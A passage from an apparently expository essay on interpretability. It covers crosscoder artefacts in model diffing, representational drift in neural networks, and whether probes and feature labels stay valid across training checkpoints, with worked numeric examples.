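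The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses separate features for the same thing in the two models. A shared feature with a length of 2 in each model has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. Two separate features, one for each model, with a length of 2 in their own model and zero in the other, also have a total penalty of 4. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues checked for these artefacts by measuring how well each supposedly new feature accounts for the base model's activations, including the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In one crosscoder with 16,384 features, the length test classified 265 as specific to the chat model and 14,652 as shared. On one of the team's measures, 17.7% of the 265, or about 47, fell within the range covering the middle 95% of shared features. The team also tried a rule called BatchTopK, which limits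 how many features can be active and so favours one shared feature over two separate ones. It greatly reduced both artefacts.

The same weaknesses may affect studies of pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues used the vulnerable kind of penalty. A feature whose length has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint has no measurable effect there, so some features that seemed specific to one checkpoint may have existed at others. Ge and colleagues' penalty has a different shape, but it too is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. They argue that splitting a shared feature would waste the crosscoder's limited supply of features, and report that splitting was rare and occurred among very active features.

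Even a genuinely new feature may represent something less interesting than a new concept. Many of the chat-specific features in Minder and colleagues' 73,728-feature crosscoder seemed to respond mainly to the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes avoiding the official markers when comparing two versions of Gemma 2, because they often disrupted the base model. The choice of format can therefore affect which features a comparison finds. A feature that responds to a marker is good evidence of a new proximal sensitivity, but not of new content about, say, the user's wishes.

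### Drift without loss of performance

Hidden activations can change even when the network has nothing left to learn. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in how a system represents a task while its performance on that task stays the same. The activations do not just fluctuate around a fixed average.

A network's hidden activations can change while its outputs stay the same. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with activation *wx* and output *vwx*. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives the same outputs. If *w* moves from 1 to 2 and *v* from 1 to 0.5, an input of 0.4 still gives an output of 0.4, but its hidden activation rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A probe that classifies activations above 0.5 as "large" would now classify this input differently, although the network still computes the same function.

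*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) analyses a larger network of this kind. The weights that achieve the lowest loss form a continuous surface, and the random order of the training examples can keep moving the network along it. Kyle Aitken and colleagues showed in 2022 that different kinds of noise during training produce different patterns of drift.

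Neuroscientists have observed representational drift in the hippocampus and in the visual and sensorimotor systems. They cannot directly observe a brain's learning rule or all its connections, so artificial networks offer a more controlled comparison. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes training ResNet-18 on a sequence of image tasks and recurrent networks on a set of cognitive tasks. The experiments compare plain sequential training with methods that protect earlier learning, such as replaying old examples, to see whether each leaves a recognisable pattern of drift.

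Drift changes the vehicle. On a theory that ties content to a task function, the content can stay the same if later layers adjust as *v* did. The researcher's probe adjusts only if someone retrains it.

### How long a probe or label lasts

Researchers usually retrain probes at each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues did this to test whether the length of a direction reflects a feature's strength. The probe errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, which supports using length as a measure of strength but does not show whether a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint would still have worked.

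In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) also retrained their probes, using nine language tasks and versions of BERT with five random seeds. Performance rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They then measured the angles between the subspaces (sets of directions) that the probes used. Subspaces were typically around 60 degrees apart within a training run, but more than 80 degrees apart between models with different seeds.

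An invented example illustrates what such angles could mean for an old probe. Suppose two groups of activations have means of 1 and −1 along one direction, with random variation of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. A probe along that direction classifies 97.7% of them correctly. If the direction separating the groups turns by 60 degrees, the old probe's accuracy falls to 84.1%, and at 80 degrees it falls to 63.6%, while a new probe along the new direction still gets 97.7%. Real probes may also point in different directions because several directions work equally well, so an angle alone does not establish that an old probe would fail.

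A direct test would apply both the old probe and a new one to the later checkpoint:

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the information remains along a similar direction |
| fails | succeeds | the information remains, but its direction has changed |
| fails | fails | a linear probe can no longer read the information |

Even when both probes succeed, the part that the information plays in training may have changed. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied this with 12 linguistic properties at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained new probes at each checkpoint and measured how sensitive the model's loss was to changes in the directions the probes used. If these directions receive a share π of the total squared gradient and make up *k*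 of the layer's *n* dimensions, the score is:

log₂[π / (k/n)]

A score of 2 means the loss is four times as sensitive to these directions as to random ones. The researchers subtracted the score for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels to remove the effect of memorising words. For 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B, the first peak in sensitivity came before the steepest improvement in the probes.

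For several properties, such as parts of speech, sensitivity later declined while probe scores stayed high. The model may have come to rely less on those directions, or it may already have used them so well that small changes no longer affected the loss much. Removing the directions at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

A label must be tested separately, by using the old description to predict which new inputs will activate the feature at the later checkpoint. Successful predictions would show that the feature's proximal sensitivity had lasted, but its content may still have changed. In the chest-pain example, the label "descriptions of chest pain" and a probe for such descriptions would both pass their tests after fine-tuning, even if the cluster had come to represent that the patient needs an ambulance.
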